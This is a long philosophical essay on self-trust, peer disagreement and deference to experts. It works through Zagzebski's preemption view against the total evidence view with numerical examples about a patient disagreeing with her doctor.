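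She then adds the principle that a rational person treats like cases alike. Other normal adults have the same natural desire for truth and the same general powers, so a person who trusts herself should trust them too. On this view, the mere fact that somebody believes something always gives me some reason to believe it, though other reasons may outweigh it. The reason is stronger if I judge that the person is conscientious. Zagzebski (2017) defines conscientiousness in *Trust in Others and Self-Trust* as using one's faculties as well as one can to get the truth.

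Self-trust can even lead a person to trust someone else more than herself. If she conscientiously judges that another person is better placed to answer a question, then trusting her own judgment means believing that person's answer over the one she would have reached alone. Zagzebski adds that the authority's view should then replace the believer's own reasons, which is the preemption view. She also extends the argument to emotions and to communities, which she thinks must trust other communities for the same reason that individuals must trust other individuals.

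### When two people disagree about a race

Foley and Zagzebski differ most when opinions conflict. Suppose I think the last bus leaves at nine, and a stranger thinks it leaves at ten. Foley holds that my own opinion removes my initial reason to trust him. I trusted him only because I trusted myself, and on this question trusting myself means thinking he is wrong. I would need a special reason to listen to him, such as knowing that he drives the bus. Zagzebski holds that his opinion still counts for something even without such a reason. Catherine Elgin, in *Persistent disagreement*, lists Foley among the philosophers who think it reasonable to keep one's opinion when an equally capable person disagrees.

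In *Reflection and Disagreement* (2006), the Princeton philosopher Adam Elga gave the best-known argument against favouring one's own side. He imagines two friends who consider each other equally good judges and who watch a race between two horses. One becomes confident that Horse A won, and the other that Horse B did. Suppose the first friend may be 70 percent confident that he is right, simply because the opinion is his. If they disagree about a hundred races and he applies the same rule each time, he will expect to have been right in about seventy. As in Roxanne's mistake with the fuel gauge, he will then have strong evidence that he is the better judge, although nobody has told him a single result.

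The arithmetic shows what he would actually need. If both friends pick the winner 80 percent of the time, and their errors are independent, then each is equally likely to be the one who is right when they disagree. If the first friend is right 90 percent of the time and the second 80 percent, the first should be 69 percent confident in a disagreement:

0.9 × 0.2 / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8) ≈ 0.69

So someone with half his friend's error rate can reasonably be 70 percent confident when they disagree, but he needs evidence for that difference besides the disagreements themselves. By the same formula, the weaker judge should be only 31 percent confident in his own pick, which fits Zagzebski's claim that a person should sometimes trust others more than herself.

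Elga calls his position the equal weight view, though it doesn't always require splitting the difference. On this view, a person should ask how likely he would have thought he was to be right if he had known the circumstances of the disagreement before working through the question. In an example Elga takes from David Christensen, two friends divide the bill for a modest dinner, and one gets $28 each while the other gets $280. The first friend can reasonably favour his own answer, because he would have expected that when a friend's figure looks absurd, the friend has usually made the mistake.

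This argument challenges Foley, because he relies on other people being broadly like me. If that similarity gives me reason to believe strangers, it is hard to see why it should give me none when one of them disagrees with me. Foley could answer that broad similarity is much weaker than equality, and that he never said a stranger was as good a judge as I am. That would justify giving the stranger's opinion less weight than mine, but not ignoring it.

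Elga's view is much less helpful about politics and morality. In his example, Ann and Beth disagree about abortion and also about souls, rights and the treatment of dying infants. Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of these questions, so she doesn't regard her as an equal on abortion and need not give her view equal weight. Ann seems to be rating Beth as less reliable because Beth disagrees with her, as the racegoer did with his friend. Elga replies that if Ann set aside her views on all these questions at once, she would have no definite opinion left about how reliable Beth is, so the equal weight view would not settle what she should do. Even if he is right, the view then gives no guidance about many of the disagreements that matter most to people.

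### The rotten bridge

Elizabeth Fricker, the local reductionist who asked hearers to monitor speakers, rejects the step from self-trust to trust in others. She grants that people have similar basic faculties, which make them reliable about mundane matters, such as whether there is a table in the room. But people seldom tell one another such things. Whether someone is right about which laptop to buy, or about what happened at a meeting, depends on training, care and where the person has been. A shared education might give me reason to trust people who went to my school, but not anyone I happen to meet at a bus stop. And I can have reason to trust my doctor because she trained at an excellent medical school, without comparing her with myself.

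Fricker's deeper objection is that people rely on their own faculties because they cannot do otherwise, whereas an adult can decline to believe other people. Someone running from a predator may have no choice but to cross a ravine on a rotten-looking bridge. If he gets across, he isn't being inconsistent when he later refuses to walk over similar bridges without a good reason to cross. Baril makes a similar point against Zagzebski. If I trust myself because someone will give me a cupcake for doing so, I have no reason to trust Joe, however similar his faculties are to mine, unless I will get another cupcake for trusting him.

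This seems right about trust that rests only on necessity, but it doesn't undermine Foley's second step. Most people not only rely on what they learned as children but also believe that it is largely true, and they can hardly believe this while thinking that the people who taught them were usually wrong. A consistent person therefore has to give some credit to her teachers and to the people *they* learned from, which is enough to rule out egotism. This argument doesn't show that she should trust the next stranger she meets. For that, she may need the ordinary kind of evidence that Morris had about people who give directions.

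Fricker also suspects that universalism appeals to people because they think they morally owe one another a presumption of competence, much as a court presumes innocence. She replies that respect for a speaker is not evidence that what he says is true. One can show respect by listening carefully and being ready to reconsider.

### A father who cannot believe his son is dead

Another objection to Zagzebski's use of inner harmony is that a mind can be harmonious and badly mistaken. Jensen Alex, Valerie Joly Chock, Kyle Mallard and Jonathan Matheson described a father who has strong evidence that his son died in a war but cannot bring himself to believe it. He could restore harmony by giving up every belief that conflicts with his son being alive.

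Zagzebski replied that the father would have to spend the rest of his life inventing reasons why sources he has always trusted are wrong this time, because his son will never come home and new reports will keep coming. He is not being conscientious, because he is trying to keep the belief whether or not it is true. If he really cannot accept the death, she says, he cannot be rational about it.

The reply deals with the father by appealing to his aim. Harmony is then only an imperfect test of whether someone is reaching the truth, since a man who sincerely wants the truth but lives among people who share his prejudices may never feel any conflict. Zagzebski accepts that communities can support and even cause prejudice, and she thinks this makes it more important to listen to outsiders, who are the most likely to notice it. Her advice is good, but it won't help a man who is prejudiced against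 those outsiders.

### People who trust themselves too little

All these arguments concern how far a person who already trusts herself should trust others. The philosopher Karen Jones, in *The Politics of Intellectual Self-Trust* (2012), points out that how much a person trusts herself depends partly on how others treat her. Jones regards self-trust as an attitude that includes feelings as well as beliefs and affects how readily a person relies on her conclusions, how often she rechecks them and whether she will state them to others. People can come to trust themselves less than their abilities deserve if others habitually disbelieve them, or too much if others habitually defer to them.

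Fricker's point that self-trust is unavoidable doesn't help here, because a student can easily stop relying on her ability to judge an argument, even though nobody can stop relying on their eyes and memory altogether. If she also treats like cases alike, as Zagzebski recommends, she may extend her distrust to other people like her.

Elga's method can mislead her as well, because it takes her estimate of her own ability as given. Suppose she and a classmate are both right 80 percent of the time about questions with two possible answers, but years of discouragement have convinced her that she is right only 60 percent of the time. When they disagree, she will be 27 percent confident in her answer when she should be 50 percent confident. Elga says that giving one's own view too little weight is as much a mistake as giving it too much. To correct the error, she needs to find out how often her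 answers were right, as judged by someone who doesn't share the low opinion of her, because counting disagreements alone won't show her that.

In the film *Gaslight* (1944), a husband secretly makes the lamps in the house go dim and persuades his wife that she is imagining it. She has every reason Descartes had to trust her own eyes, but she no longer can. She recovers her confidence when a detective sees the lamps go dim too.

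## Whether a doctor's judgment should replace the patient's own reasons

Patients who disagree with their doctors are more often wrong than right, and many of them know this. They are unlike the wife in *Gaslight*, who was right about the lamps and needed only someone to confirm it. Suppose a woman who has had migraines for twenty years starts getting headaches almost every day. She thinks her migraines are getting worse, because the new headaches feel like the old ones and her mother's migraines got worse at the same age. Her doctor thinks the headaches come from her painkillers, which can cause headaches in people who take them too often. She knows the doctor is right about such questions more often than she is.

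On the preemption view, the patient should replace her own reasons with the doctor's opinion, while on the total evidence view, she should weigh the two together. Both views will probably lead her to blame the painkillers, but they differ on how confident she should be and what she should base her belief on.

### From orders to beliefs

Joseph Raz, an Israeli philosopher of law, developed the idea of preemption to explain how it can be rational to obey someone. McMyler (2014), in *Epistemic Authority, Pre-emption, and Normative Power*, explains that for Raz, authorities perform a service by helping people act on reasons they already have. Drivers, for instance, have good reason to avoid collisions, and they do so better by obeying traffic laws than by each making up their own rules. A driver who accepts the law's authority stops at a red light without weighing the law against her hurry. Raz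 calls the law's demand a preemptive reason because it replaces her other reasons. He thinks the normal way to show that someone has authority over a person is to show that the person would comply better with her own reasons by following the authority's orders than by trying to follow those reasons directly.

Zagzebski applied this account to belief. Her version has four parts, which in the patient's case come to the following:

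- Content-independence: the patient has a reason to believe whatever the doctor believes about the headaches. If the doctor had blamed the migraines, the patient would have had the same reason to blame them too.
- Preemption: the doctor's belief replaces the patient's other reasons on that question.
- Dependency: the doctor must have formed the belief in a way that the patient conscientiously thinks worth imitating.
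- Justification: the patient must conscientiously judge that she will do better by believing the doctor than by working out the answer herself.

Zagzebski claims that the patient can remember her mother's migraines but shouldn't use them in deciding what to believe about her own.

Critics doubt that Raz's account transfers neatly to belief. He wrote that an order replaces only "some of" a person's other reasons, and the philosopher Katherine Dormandy points out that he meant the reasons for disobeying. The law against killing gives everyone a sufficient reason not to kill, but Raz thought it better to refrain because killing is wrong. Zagzebski's version replaces the reasons on both sides. McMyler objects that Raz's authorities issue orders, while some of Zagzebski's don't. In one of her examples, someone who can't find a lecture room follows a group of people going to the lecture. They haven't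 told him anything, so McMyler doubts that they exercised any authority over him. This objection doesn't apply to the patient, because her doctor has given her an opinion.

Keren accepts preemption, but in *Zagzebski on Authority and Preemption in the Domain of Belief* he identifies a more important difference. A government that tells everyone to drive on the left gives drivers a reason they did not have before. A doctor cannot make it any more likely that painkillers cause the headaches by saying that they do. If she had no good reason for her diagnosis, the patient has acquired only a misleading one. Keren concludes that the patient needs grounds for thinking the doctor has good reasons, and that her being the better judge of the two is not enough. In his example, Al is very likely to get a question wrong, and Sue, a second-year student, is slightly less likely to. Al is not justified in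 believing Sue's answer merely because his own is more likely to be wrong.

### The track record argument

Raz's main argument for preemption concerns someone who is deciding whether to sell some shares and can consult a financial expert. Zagzebski uses it for belief as well. It runs roughly as follows:

1. The expert is right more often than I am.
2. If I always follow her, I will be right as often as she is.
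3. If I only give her opinion extra weight, my own opinion will sometimes win.
4. When it does, I will be wrong more often than she would have been.
5. So I do best if I let her judgment replace mine altogether.

To test the argument, suppose that the doctor correctly answers 90 percent of yes-or-no questions about the patient's health and the patient 70 percent, and that their errors are independent, so the doctor is no more likely to be wrong on the questions the patient gets wrong than on the rest. In a hundred questions, they are both right on 63 and both wrong on 3. They disagree on the other 34, of which the doctor is right on 27 and the patient on 7.

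A patient who always follows the doctor gets 90 of 100 answers right. If she overrules the doctor on a random half of their disagreements, she loses 13.5 correct answers on average and gains 3.5, so her score falls to 80. Her own judgment is right on 70 percent of all the questions but on only 21 percent of those where she disagrees with the doctor, because disagreement with a better judge is a sign that she is wrong. Raz was therefore mistaken to say that a person's error rate stays the same on the questions where she still contradicts the expert.

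Zagzebski also cites experiments, described in Lackey's *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, in which rats do better than people at predicting whether the next flash of light will be green or red. The green light flashes 75 percent of the time and the red light the rest. Rats always choose green, so they are right 75 percent of the time. People tend to predict green on about 75 percent of the trials, so they are right only 62.5 percent of the time. A patient makes the same mistake if she sometimes overrules her doctor with no particular reason to do so in those cases.

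The third step is the weak one. As Lackey points out, someone who treats an expert's opinion as evidence so strong that it always outweighs her own will do as well as someone who preempts. In the example, the doctor's opinion favours her answer by 9 to 1, and the patient's favours the opposite answer by 7 to 3. Together they favour the doctor's answer by 27 to 7, so a patient who weighs both opinions correctly will never overrule the doctor and will also score 90. The track record argument is a good argument against giving one's own opinion too much weight, but it doesn't show that the right weight is zero.

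Lackey also thinks that a layperson can do better than the expert by following the expert except when the layperson knows the expert is wrong. Suppose the patient feels certain about 25 of the hundred questions, perhaps the ones about what sets off her migraines, and is right on 94 percent of these and 62 percent of the rest. Her overall score is still 70 percent. If she follows her own judgment on those 25 questions and the doctor's on the other 75, she will get 91 right. The philosopher Sofia Bokros, who has restated the track record argument in terms of credence, replies that the doctor is then not an authority for this patient on those 25 questions. That reply rescues the argument, but it requires the patient to work out where the doctor's authority ends, which she can do only by assessing how good her own judgment is.

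Keren objects that someone deciding what to believe can avoid a possible error by suspending judgment, an option missing from Raz's example, where putting off a decision about shares is in effect a decision not to sell. If the patient suspends judgment whenever she and the doctor disagree, she will have 3 false beliefs and 63 true ones, compared with the doctor's 10 false and 90 true. She gives up 27 true beliefs to avoid 7 false ones, which is worthwhile only if a false belief is nearly four times as bad as a true one is good. Keren is right that always following the expert is not the best way to avoid error. But few patients would want to give up so many true beliefs to avoid error when they could hold the doctor's opinion with a little less confidence.

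### Agreement, disagreement and confidence

The doctor is right on 63 of the 66 questions on which she and the patient agree, or about 95 percent, and on 27 of the 34 on which they disagree, or about 79 percent. So the patient's own opinion never changes which answer the patient should accept, but it does change how confident the patient should be. A patient who is 95 percent confident might stop taking the pills at once, but might want another test first at 79 percent.

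The gain disappears if the doctor has already made full use of the patient's evidence. Suppose the patient has shown her a headache diary and explained her reasons, and that the doctor's 90 percent record already reflects what she learns from patients in this way. If she has weighed the patient's reasons correctly, she is just as likely to be right when the patient disagrees as when she agrees. (For the patient to be right 70 percent of the time as before, the two must now agree on 75 questions.)

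One can compare the two situations with the Brier score, which measures inaccuracy by squaring the distance between a credence and the truth, so lower scores are better. A credence of 0.9 scores 0.01 if the claim is true and 0.81 if it is false. The table gives the average scores of a patient who always adopts the doctor's credence of 0.9 and of one who moves to 0.95 if she had agreed with the doctor and to 0.79 if she had not.

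| | Independent errors | Doctor has already used the patient's evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Questions in 100 on which they agree | 66 | 75 |
| Doctor right when they agree | 95% | 90% |
| Doctor right when they disagree | 79% | 90% |
| Score for adopting the doctor's credence | 0.090 | 0.090 |
| Score for adjusting it | 0.084 | 0.095 |

A patient loses a little accuracy if she ignores her own opinion when it is independent, and about as much if she counts it again when the doctor has already taken it into account. Relying on her own opinion alone would be far worse than either mistake, with a score of 0.21.

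### Evidence the doctor has already counted

Grundmann argues for preemption without relying on track records. He imagines a pupil, Sara, whose teacher tells her Einstein discovered that it is not true that two events are either simultaneous or not. Her everyday experience conflicts with this, but Einstein had everyday experience too and must have taken it into account. If Sara adds hers to his testimony, she will end up at least slightly less confident than he was, and the difference will probably be a mistake. She may have counted the same evidence twice, used evidence that he knew to be irrelevant or false, or weighed evidence badly. Grundmann concludes that Einstein's testimony undercuts her other reasons, much as the news about the red lighting undercut Fred's reason for thinking the widgets were red. This makes preemption much less mysterious, because everyone accepts that undercutting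 defeaters exist.

The argument works only if Sara has no reason to think that she has relevant evidence Einstein lacked, that he relied on considerations from outside physics, or that the same evidence could rationally support more than one answer. Grundmann believes that laypeople dealing with experts usually meet these conditions. He also limits preemption to reasons that belong to the expert's field. If a doctor studies a brain scan and tells a patient that he is in no pain, the patient can go on believing that he is in pain, because he doesn't use the doctor's methods to know about it.

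The first condition is plausible for Einstein and a schoolgirl, but patients often know things that their doctors have not heard. The woman with headaches knows how many pills she really takes, and she may never have been asked about her mother. A doctor who has not seen the patient's headache diary, like the cardiologist who had not read the trials of a new drug, may be less of an authority on the headaches than her general record suggests. Jäger retells a story from the philosopher Józef Bocheński, who as a trainee pilot carefully planned a long flight at 9,500 feet. His instructor called the plan nonsense, told him to take another route at 5,500 feet, gave no reason and flew off. Bocheński eventually followed him. He could reasonably assume that the instructor knew the route better, but he had no evidence that the instructor had considered his calculations.

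Even if the doctor has all the patient's evidence, the patient's opinion can still add something. Suppose they separately count the pills recorded in the diary. If their totals match, both should be more confident, since two people seldom make the same slip. Whether the patient's agreement is informative therefore depends on why doctors are wrong in the remaining 10 percent of cases. A second opinion can reveal slips, but it can't help where the evidence misleads everyone who looks at it. Grundmann's argument is strongest for errors caused by misleading evidence.

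In earlier work with Jan Constantin, Grundmann suggested that a question leaves the expert's field once a layperson has a method for answering it that is at least as good. For example, an astronomer predicts that a comet will be visible tonight, and anyone with good eyes can go out and look. Jäger objects that, on this view, the astronomer loses her authority when someone looks and sees the comet, even though the sighting proves her right. The suggestion also doesn't cover the pills, because the patient can be worse at arithmetic than the doctor and still provide a useful check.

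Grundmann's 2026 book presents preemption as a kind of higher-order defeat, in which a person learns something that gives her reason to distrust her own assessment of the evidence, and replies to the ten most common objections to the view. According to the summary on PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers' work, the book holds that expert testimony "partly preempts" a layperson's critical reasoning. The word "partly" matters because a patient whose undisclosed evidence isn't preempted is already weighing some reasons of her own. In his 2025 article *Deferring to Experts and Thinking for Oneself*, Grundmann argues that letting laypeople decide whether to defer, and to whom, isn't enough to reconcile deference with thinking for oneself.

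### Good reasons left unused

Most discussions of preemption concern disagreement. Suppose instead that the patient already suspected the painkillers because her headaches were mildest in a week when she had run out of them. The doctor then tells her that the pills are the cause. On Zagzebski's view, she should now believe this only because the doctor does, so she must stop relying on her own good reason for a true belief just when an expert has confirmed that belief. Dormandy and Jäger both think this leaves her epistemically worse off.

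Dormandy argues that two reasons usually support a belief better than one. If *a* is the fact that the authority believes *p*, and *r* is some other good reason for *p*, then in many cases

P(*p* | *a* and *r*) > P(*p* | *a*)

She restricts the claim to people who have looked into a subject a little and can understand some of the evidence. If *p* is true, she says, it should have left traces outside the minds of experts, and such people can be expected to find some of them. In the 90/70 example, her inequality holds when the doctor's and patient's errors are independent, since the patient's agreement then raises the probability from 90 to 95 percent. It fails when the doctor has already used the traces the patient found, because the patient's agreement then leaves the probability at 90 percent. Dormandy and Grundmann are therefore each right about some patients, depending on what the doctor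 has heard and how she used it.

Jäger is less worried about double counting. He argues that if the patient knows the doctor's belief rests partly on the week without pills, that knowledge is a more complex reason than the week itself, and it is hard to see why the patient could not add the two together. But two reasons can be distinct without giving independent support. Someone who reads a weather forecast and then learns which satellite pictures the forecaster used has learned something new, but usually has no better idea of whether it will rain.

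Dormandy also argues that more evidence makes a belief more stable. She compares two polls before the Brexit referendum, one of 100 people and one of 100,000, in which half plan to vote "remain". Adding ten "leave" voters would cut the "remain" share to 45 percent in the first poll and barely change it in the second. Similarly, suppose the patient learns that her doctor's diploma is a forgery. She can go back to being 70 percent confident if she has kept her own reasons, but she is back at 50 percent if she has relied only on the doctor and forgotten her own reasons, even if the doctor had taken them all into account.

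Zagzebski could reply that preempted reasons remain available, so the patient can start using them again when she discovers the forgery. This is true in principle, but people tend to forget reasons they no longer use, so the patient would do well to keep her diary. Jäger also doubts whether anyone can keep a reason in mind, consider it good and yet give it no role in what she believes.

### Trust and advice

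Keren rejects the track record argument but defends preemption by appealing to the nature of trust. He argues that to trust someone is to see a reason not to take precautions. Parents who trust a babysitter, for example, see her trustworthiness as a reason not to install cameras around the house. Weighing other evidence is a precaution against being told something false, so trusting a speaker means seeing a reason not to weigh it. Keren supports this by comparing two speakers. If Trevor says "Trust me" and we believe him without considering anything else we know, he can't criticise us for ignoring the other evidence. But Esther could criticise us for ignoring it if she had only given us strong evidence for the same conclusion.

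Jäger replies that trust comes in degrees, so a person can be less vigilant without giving up all vigilance. He adds that Keren has explained what full trust involves but not shown when it is reasonable. The babysitter example also seems to support less than Keren claims. Parents may decide against cameras because they cost money and show suspicion, but they don't then have to ignore a child they can hear crying. Similarly, a patient can trust her doctor enough not to check up on her and still take account of what she already knows. Most doctors would be alarmed if a patient ignored a new symptom out of trust in them.

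Lackey thinks that people should always treat experts as advisers. Her model is the expert witness in court. Jurors don't have to believe what a witness says about the fingerprints, and the other side often calls an expert who disagrees. The jurors weigh both opinions with everything else they have heard. A good adviser explains her reasons, answers questions and listens to the worries of the person she is advising. Lackey argues that this makes experts easier to identify, because a layperson can judge how clear an explanation is even when she can't judge whether it is correct. But clarity is rather weak evidence of accuracy, since a quack may also explain himself clearly. Lackey accepts that an adviser must also be reliable, but the layperson still has to find out who is reliable.

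One of Lackey's cases shows why advice matters. Matilda, a cancer specialist, has a day off when a patient's scans arrive. A very competent colleague reads them and has time to tell her only that the diagnosis is pancreatic cancer. Matilda then tells the patient, Derek, that he has it. Lackey thinks Matilda knows this but still shouldn't have said it in that way, because she couldn't answer any questions about it. This seems right about what a specialist owes a patient, and it gives Derek good reason to complain. But he also has good reason to believe her, since her inability to explain the diagnosis doesn't make it less likely to be true.

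In *To Preempt or Not to Preempt* (2016), Lackey concluded that nobody should ever believe preemptively. More moderate critics, including Jäger, allow it when the layperson has no idea about the answer and knows that the expert is highly reliable. Arithmetic supports the moderate view. If a patient only guesses and is right half the time, the doctor is 90 percent likely to be right whether or not they agree, so the patient does equally well by ignoring her guess or by weighing it properly.

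Jarczewski (2025), in *Making sense of epistemic authority*, asks what duties laypeople could still have towards better-placed people if preemption is rejected, given the ordinary rules of evidence and the possibility that authorities abuse their position. At the least, laypeople seem to have a duty to give experts' opinions enough weight, which requires more than a polite hearing. A patient who says she has considered her doctor's view along with everything else, but sides with herself in all 34 disagreements, has weighed the evidence badly even by the standards of the total evidence view.

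### Rules for deferring

Bokros's model treats accuracy as the only thing that matters, and sets aside whether the patient understands her illness or thinks for herself. A doctor is an authority for a patient on some claim if the patient judges that the doctor's credence has higher expected accuracy than her own would have without the doctor's help. The simplest rule for such a patient is complete deference. If S is the patient's credence function, A is the doctor's and *p* is the claim that painkillers are causing the headaches, the rule is

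S(*p* | A(*p*) = *x*) = *x*

Once the patient learns that the doctor's credence is *x*, her own should be *x* too. What she thought before makes no difference, so Bokros treats this rule as the formal equivalent of preemption.

Elga, who argued for giving equals equal weight, also proposed a rule for someone with evidence that a better judge lacks. He called such a judge a guru. If *e* is the extra evidence, the rule is

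S(*p* | A(*p* | *e*) = *x*) = *x*

so the person should adopt the credence that the guru would have after learning *e*. Bokros illustrates it with an amateur detective who has been following a murder case in the newspapers. The chief inspector announces that she is highly confident that suspect A is guilty, but can't say why. The amateur then finds a piece of evidence, certainly unknown to the police, which seems to point to suspect B. Even with this evidence he may be less accurate than the inspector, since he knows so little else about the case. Yet he should not simply adopt her credence either, because she would be more accurate still if she knew what he knows. This shows that a layperson can sometimes do better than by complete deference to a real authority.

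But the amateur may not be able to predict what the inspector would think. Evidence that seems to him to incriminate B might fit her case against A. Bokros recommends that he tell her what he has found and then defer to her revised opinion. Patients can usually do this more easily than amateur detectives, since doctors ask them questions. The woman with headaches may not know whether her mother's migraines matter, but if she mentions them, she no longer needs to guess what the doctor would make of them. Elga's rule uses the amateur's evidence but gives no weight to his opinion about who did it, so on this point it remains close to the preemption view.

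Both rules assume that the patient is sure who the better judge is. Bokros thinks people should almost never be completely sure of this, so she proposes an average. If *q* is the claim that the doctor is the better judge, the patient's new credence should be

A(*p*) × S(*q*) + S(*p*) × S(not *q*)

where S(*p*) is the patient's credence before hearing the doctor's opinion. Suppose that the doctor's credence in *p* is 0.9, that the patient's was 0.3, and that the patient is 95 percent sure that the doctor is the better judge. Her new credence should be 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.05, or 0.87. Her old opinion has some influence, so Bokros concludes that the total evidence view is correct except in the rare case of complete certainty. In most dealings with experts, though, its influence will be so small that the result looks very much like preemption.

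The rule is limited because an average always lies between the two numbers that go into it. If the patient's credence had been 0.7, the average would be 0.89, slightly below the doctor's credence, but if their errors are independent, their agreement should raise hers to 0.95. Bokros acknowledges this and says the rule applies only if the patient has no evidence that the doctor lacks. The rule also moves the patient back toward her original opinion the more she doubts that the doctor is the better judge. That seems to give the doctor too little weight, because a doctor who was only as good a judge as the patient would still be worth listening to.

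The same limit applies to second opinions. Bokros says that a patient with several doctors should defer to the one she thinks is most accurate, or give them equal weight if she can't tell. Suppose two doctors, each right 90 percent of the time, both blame the painkillers. If their errors are independent, they are about 99 percent likely to be right, but averaging their credences gives only 90 percent. If the second doctor only read the first one's notes and found nothing to object to, 90 percent may be about right.

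## When an expert says something absurd or abuses trust

Zagzebski imagined a doctor who tells a patient to take 4,000 pills an hour for the rest of his life. Few patients would wait for a second opinion before refusing. Zagzebski raised the case because she saw that it might seem to refute her preemption view, on which an authority's judgment replaces a person's own reasons about the subject. The doctor's advice has always been good, so the patient has every reason to regard her as an authority. He believes that so many pills would kill him, but that belief is about medicine, so the doctor's judgment should replace it too.

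Lackey argues that this leaves him with no grounds he can use to reject the prescription. In her own example, a trusted pastor tells a woman that women are morally inferior to men. Once he has spoken, her experience of living among men and women counts for nothing, as does any contrary evidence she meets later. Lackey even doubts that the claim could strike her as absurd, since it is absurd only in light of the evidence she has set aside.

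Grundmann answers that last doubt by pointing out that replaced reasons stay in a person's mind, though the person should no longer rely on them. Similarly, someone who knows that a picture is an optical illusion still sees the illusion. Grundmann therefore calls a judgment outrageous for a person if it gives them a strong impression of being false, whatever they believe about it. Lackey's main objection remains, because the woman still needs a reason to trust her impression over the pastor.

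### Withdrawing the doctor's authority

Zagzebski replied that the patient can stop regarding the doctor as an authority, because he trusts his belief that he shouldn't take so many pills more than his judgment that the doctor is a good guide to his health. Preemption applies only while he regards the doctor as an authority, so he can refuse the pills without violating it.

Grundmann thinks this reply brings back the reasons that the patient was supposed to have given up. If the doctor's judgment has replaced the patient's medical reasons, those reasons have no weight, so he can't use them to overturn her authority. Fred, whose colleague told him that red light was shining on the widgets, is in the same position. He can't prove her wrong by looking again, however red the widgets look. He needs evidence from somewhere else, such as a third person telling him that she lied. Lackey makes the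 related complaint that someone who compares an authority's statements with what he already knows before deciding whether to keep deferring is weighing his total evidence. This also fits badly with the track record argument, which Zagzebski took to show that people should always follow an expert.

The comparison with Fred doesn't help Grundmann as much as he thinks. Fred's impressions are useless because red light would make the widgets look red whatever their colour. The doctor's prescription gives the patient no similar reason to discount the evidence that huge doses of medicine kill people. Grundmann would say that the doctor knows about this evidence and has taken it into account. Patients should normally assume so, but a prescription for 4,000 pills an hour is a good reason to wonder whether she has.

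### Reasons from outside medicine

Grundmann agrees that the patient should refuse the pills, but for a different reason. He limits preemption to reasons within the expert's field, so the layperson can still use logic, the meanings of words, knowledge from other fields, and what other experts think. The patient has never heard of anyone taking 4,000 pills an hour, and he would have if doctors prescribed it, so his doctor is probably alone in recommending it.

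The patient could also work out, without any medical knowledge, that he can't follow the advice and still sleep. An hour has only 3,600 seconds, so taking 4,000 pills an hour means swallowing more than one a second, day and night. Zagzebski chose 4,000 because 40,000 would be physically impossible to take, which would give the patient a reason to reject the advice unconnected with its absurdity, but 4,000 gives him such a reason too.

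Grundmann tests his proposal on several other cases. A forecaster predicts that it will rain potatoes in the Rhineland tomorrow. A listener needs no meteorology to know that potatoes grow underground and that a tornado, though it can pick up many things, is very unlikely to pick up only potatoes. If the forecaster also knows more physics than the listener, the listener can rely on what physicists think. In another case, Paul is dividing a restaurant bill of €242 among five friends and announces that each of them owes €450. The others can object that a part is never larger than the whole, which Paul presumably believes too. Anyone who spots an obvious contradiction in a biologist's theory can reject the theory without knowing biology. If an expert says that there are no experts, nobody can accept the claim on that expert's authority.

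Some of these answers depend on where one draws a field's boundaries. The principle that a part is never larger than the whole seems to belong to mathematics, the subject on which Paul's friends were supposed to defer. If Paul gave up the principle, Grundmann would have them appeal to the majority of mathematicians. He makes the same appeal when a calculator displays "2 + 2 = 5", so his account relies heavily on other experts' opinions.

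Grundmann even allows laypeople to outvote an expert. Suppose 1,000 people, each right slightly more than half the time, independently do a calculation and all get the same answer. He says that their agreement outweighs a contrary answer from an expert who is right 90 percent of the time. In fact, the agreement of 55 people would be enough if each were right 51 percent of the time on a yes-or-no question and their errors were independent.

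This leaves people who can't find out what anyone else thinks. Grundmann accepts that in a community cut off from other doctors, it could be rational to believe that one should take the 4,000 pills. In a similarly isolated congregation, it could be rational to believe the pastor. He says that rational beliefs are sometimes false. He concedes too much about the pills, since even isolated people can work out how few seconds they would have for each one. But that reasoning wouldn't help them reject a prescription for 100 tablets at breakfast. Grundmann considers requiring a second doctor's opinion when a life is at stake, but says the requirement would apply equally to ordinary prescriptions. Most people would want a second opinion about 100 tablets much more than about two, and to justify that difference they have to rely on their own beliefs about medicine.

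The congregation case is a worse problem for Grundmann. The woman has known many women and men and has seen for herself that the women behave no worse. The total evidence view lets her use this experience against the pastor. Grundmann could reply that she should never have considered the pastor a much better judge of morality than herself. That is plausible, but then his account of deference to experts isn't what protects her.

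### A rope around the equator

Grundmann accepts these costs partly because true claims can seem absurd too. Imagine a rope tied tightly around the equator. Someone adds 12 metres to it and lifts it evenly all the way round. Most people guess that the gap between the rope and the ground would be almost nothing, because 12 metres is so little compared with 40,000 kilometres. If *r* is the radius of the earth and *h* is the height of the gap, then

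2π(*r* + *h*) = 2π*r* + 12

so *h* = 12 / 2π, or about 1.9 metres. Most adults could walk under the rope. The radius of the earth cancels out, so the gap would be just as large if the rope had started around a football.

His other examples include the Monty Hall puzzle. A contestant picks one of three doors, one of which hides a car. The host, who knows where the car is, opens a different door with no car behind it and offers the contestant a switch to the remaining door. Studies have found that about 85 percent of people stay with their first choice, usually because they think the chances are equal. But the first choice is right only one time in three, and whenever it is wrong the car is behind the other closed door, so switching wins two times in three. A poll of 1,000 laypeople would favour the wrong answer by a wide margin, because they tend to make the same mistake.

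Grundmann thinks that a feeling of absurdity is often a useful warning in everyday life but biased against experts, because their discoveries tend to conflict with what laypeople already believe and their explanations are hard to follow. He also cites the psychologists Justin Kruger and David Dunning, whose research suggests that people who know little about a subject tend to overrate their own competence. Such people will find too many expert claims absurd. This is a problem for Lackey's suggestion that a layperson should follow the expert except when certain that the expert is wrong. Hexsel objects in *Epistemic Authorities, Preemption and Predatory Behavior* that laypeople are often certain of things that are false, and that ignorance of the subject often makes them certain.

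A defender of the total evidence view can accept all of this, because she doesn't have to trust every strong feeling. She can give such feelings little weight in probability theory and relativity, where they have misled many people, and more weight on subjects where they have been more reliable. Someone who finds a warning absurd, such as the warning that AI could end humanity, would likewise have to ask how reliable such feelings have been on similar questions. Grundmann's examples show that absurdity is often weak evidence, but not that it is never evidence.

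### Two ways to obey a rule

Sofia Bokros, who modelled deference with credences, thinks that Zagzebski's reply was basically right but incomplete. She distinguishes two readings of the requirement to defer:

- Narrow scope: if the patient considers the doctor the better judge, then rationality requires him to defer to her.
- Wide scope: rationality requires that, if the patient considers the doctor the better judge, he defers to her.

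On the narrow reading, a patient who considers the doctor the better judge must defer to her, even if he formed that opinion because she was charming or he was drunk. On the wide reading, he can either defer or give up his opinion of her, just as a driver can obey the rule "if you drink, don't drive" by staying sober. Bokros prefers the wide reading, which allows Zagzebski's patient to stop regarding the doctor as an authority on this question.

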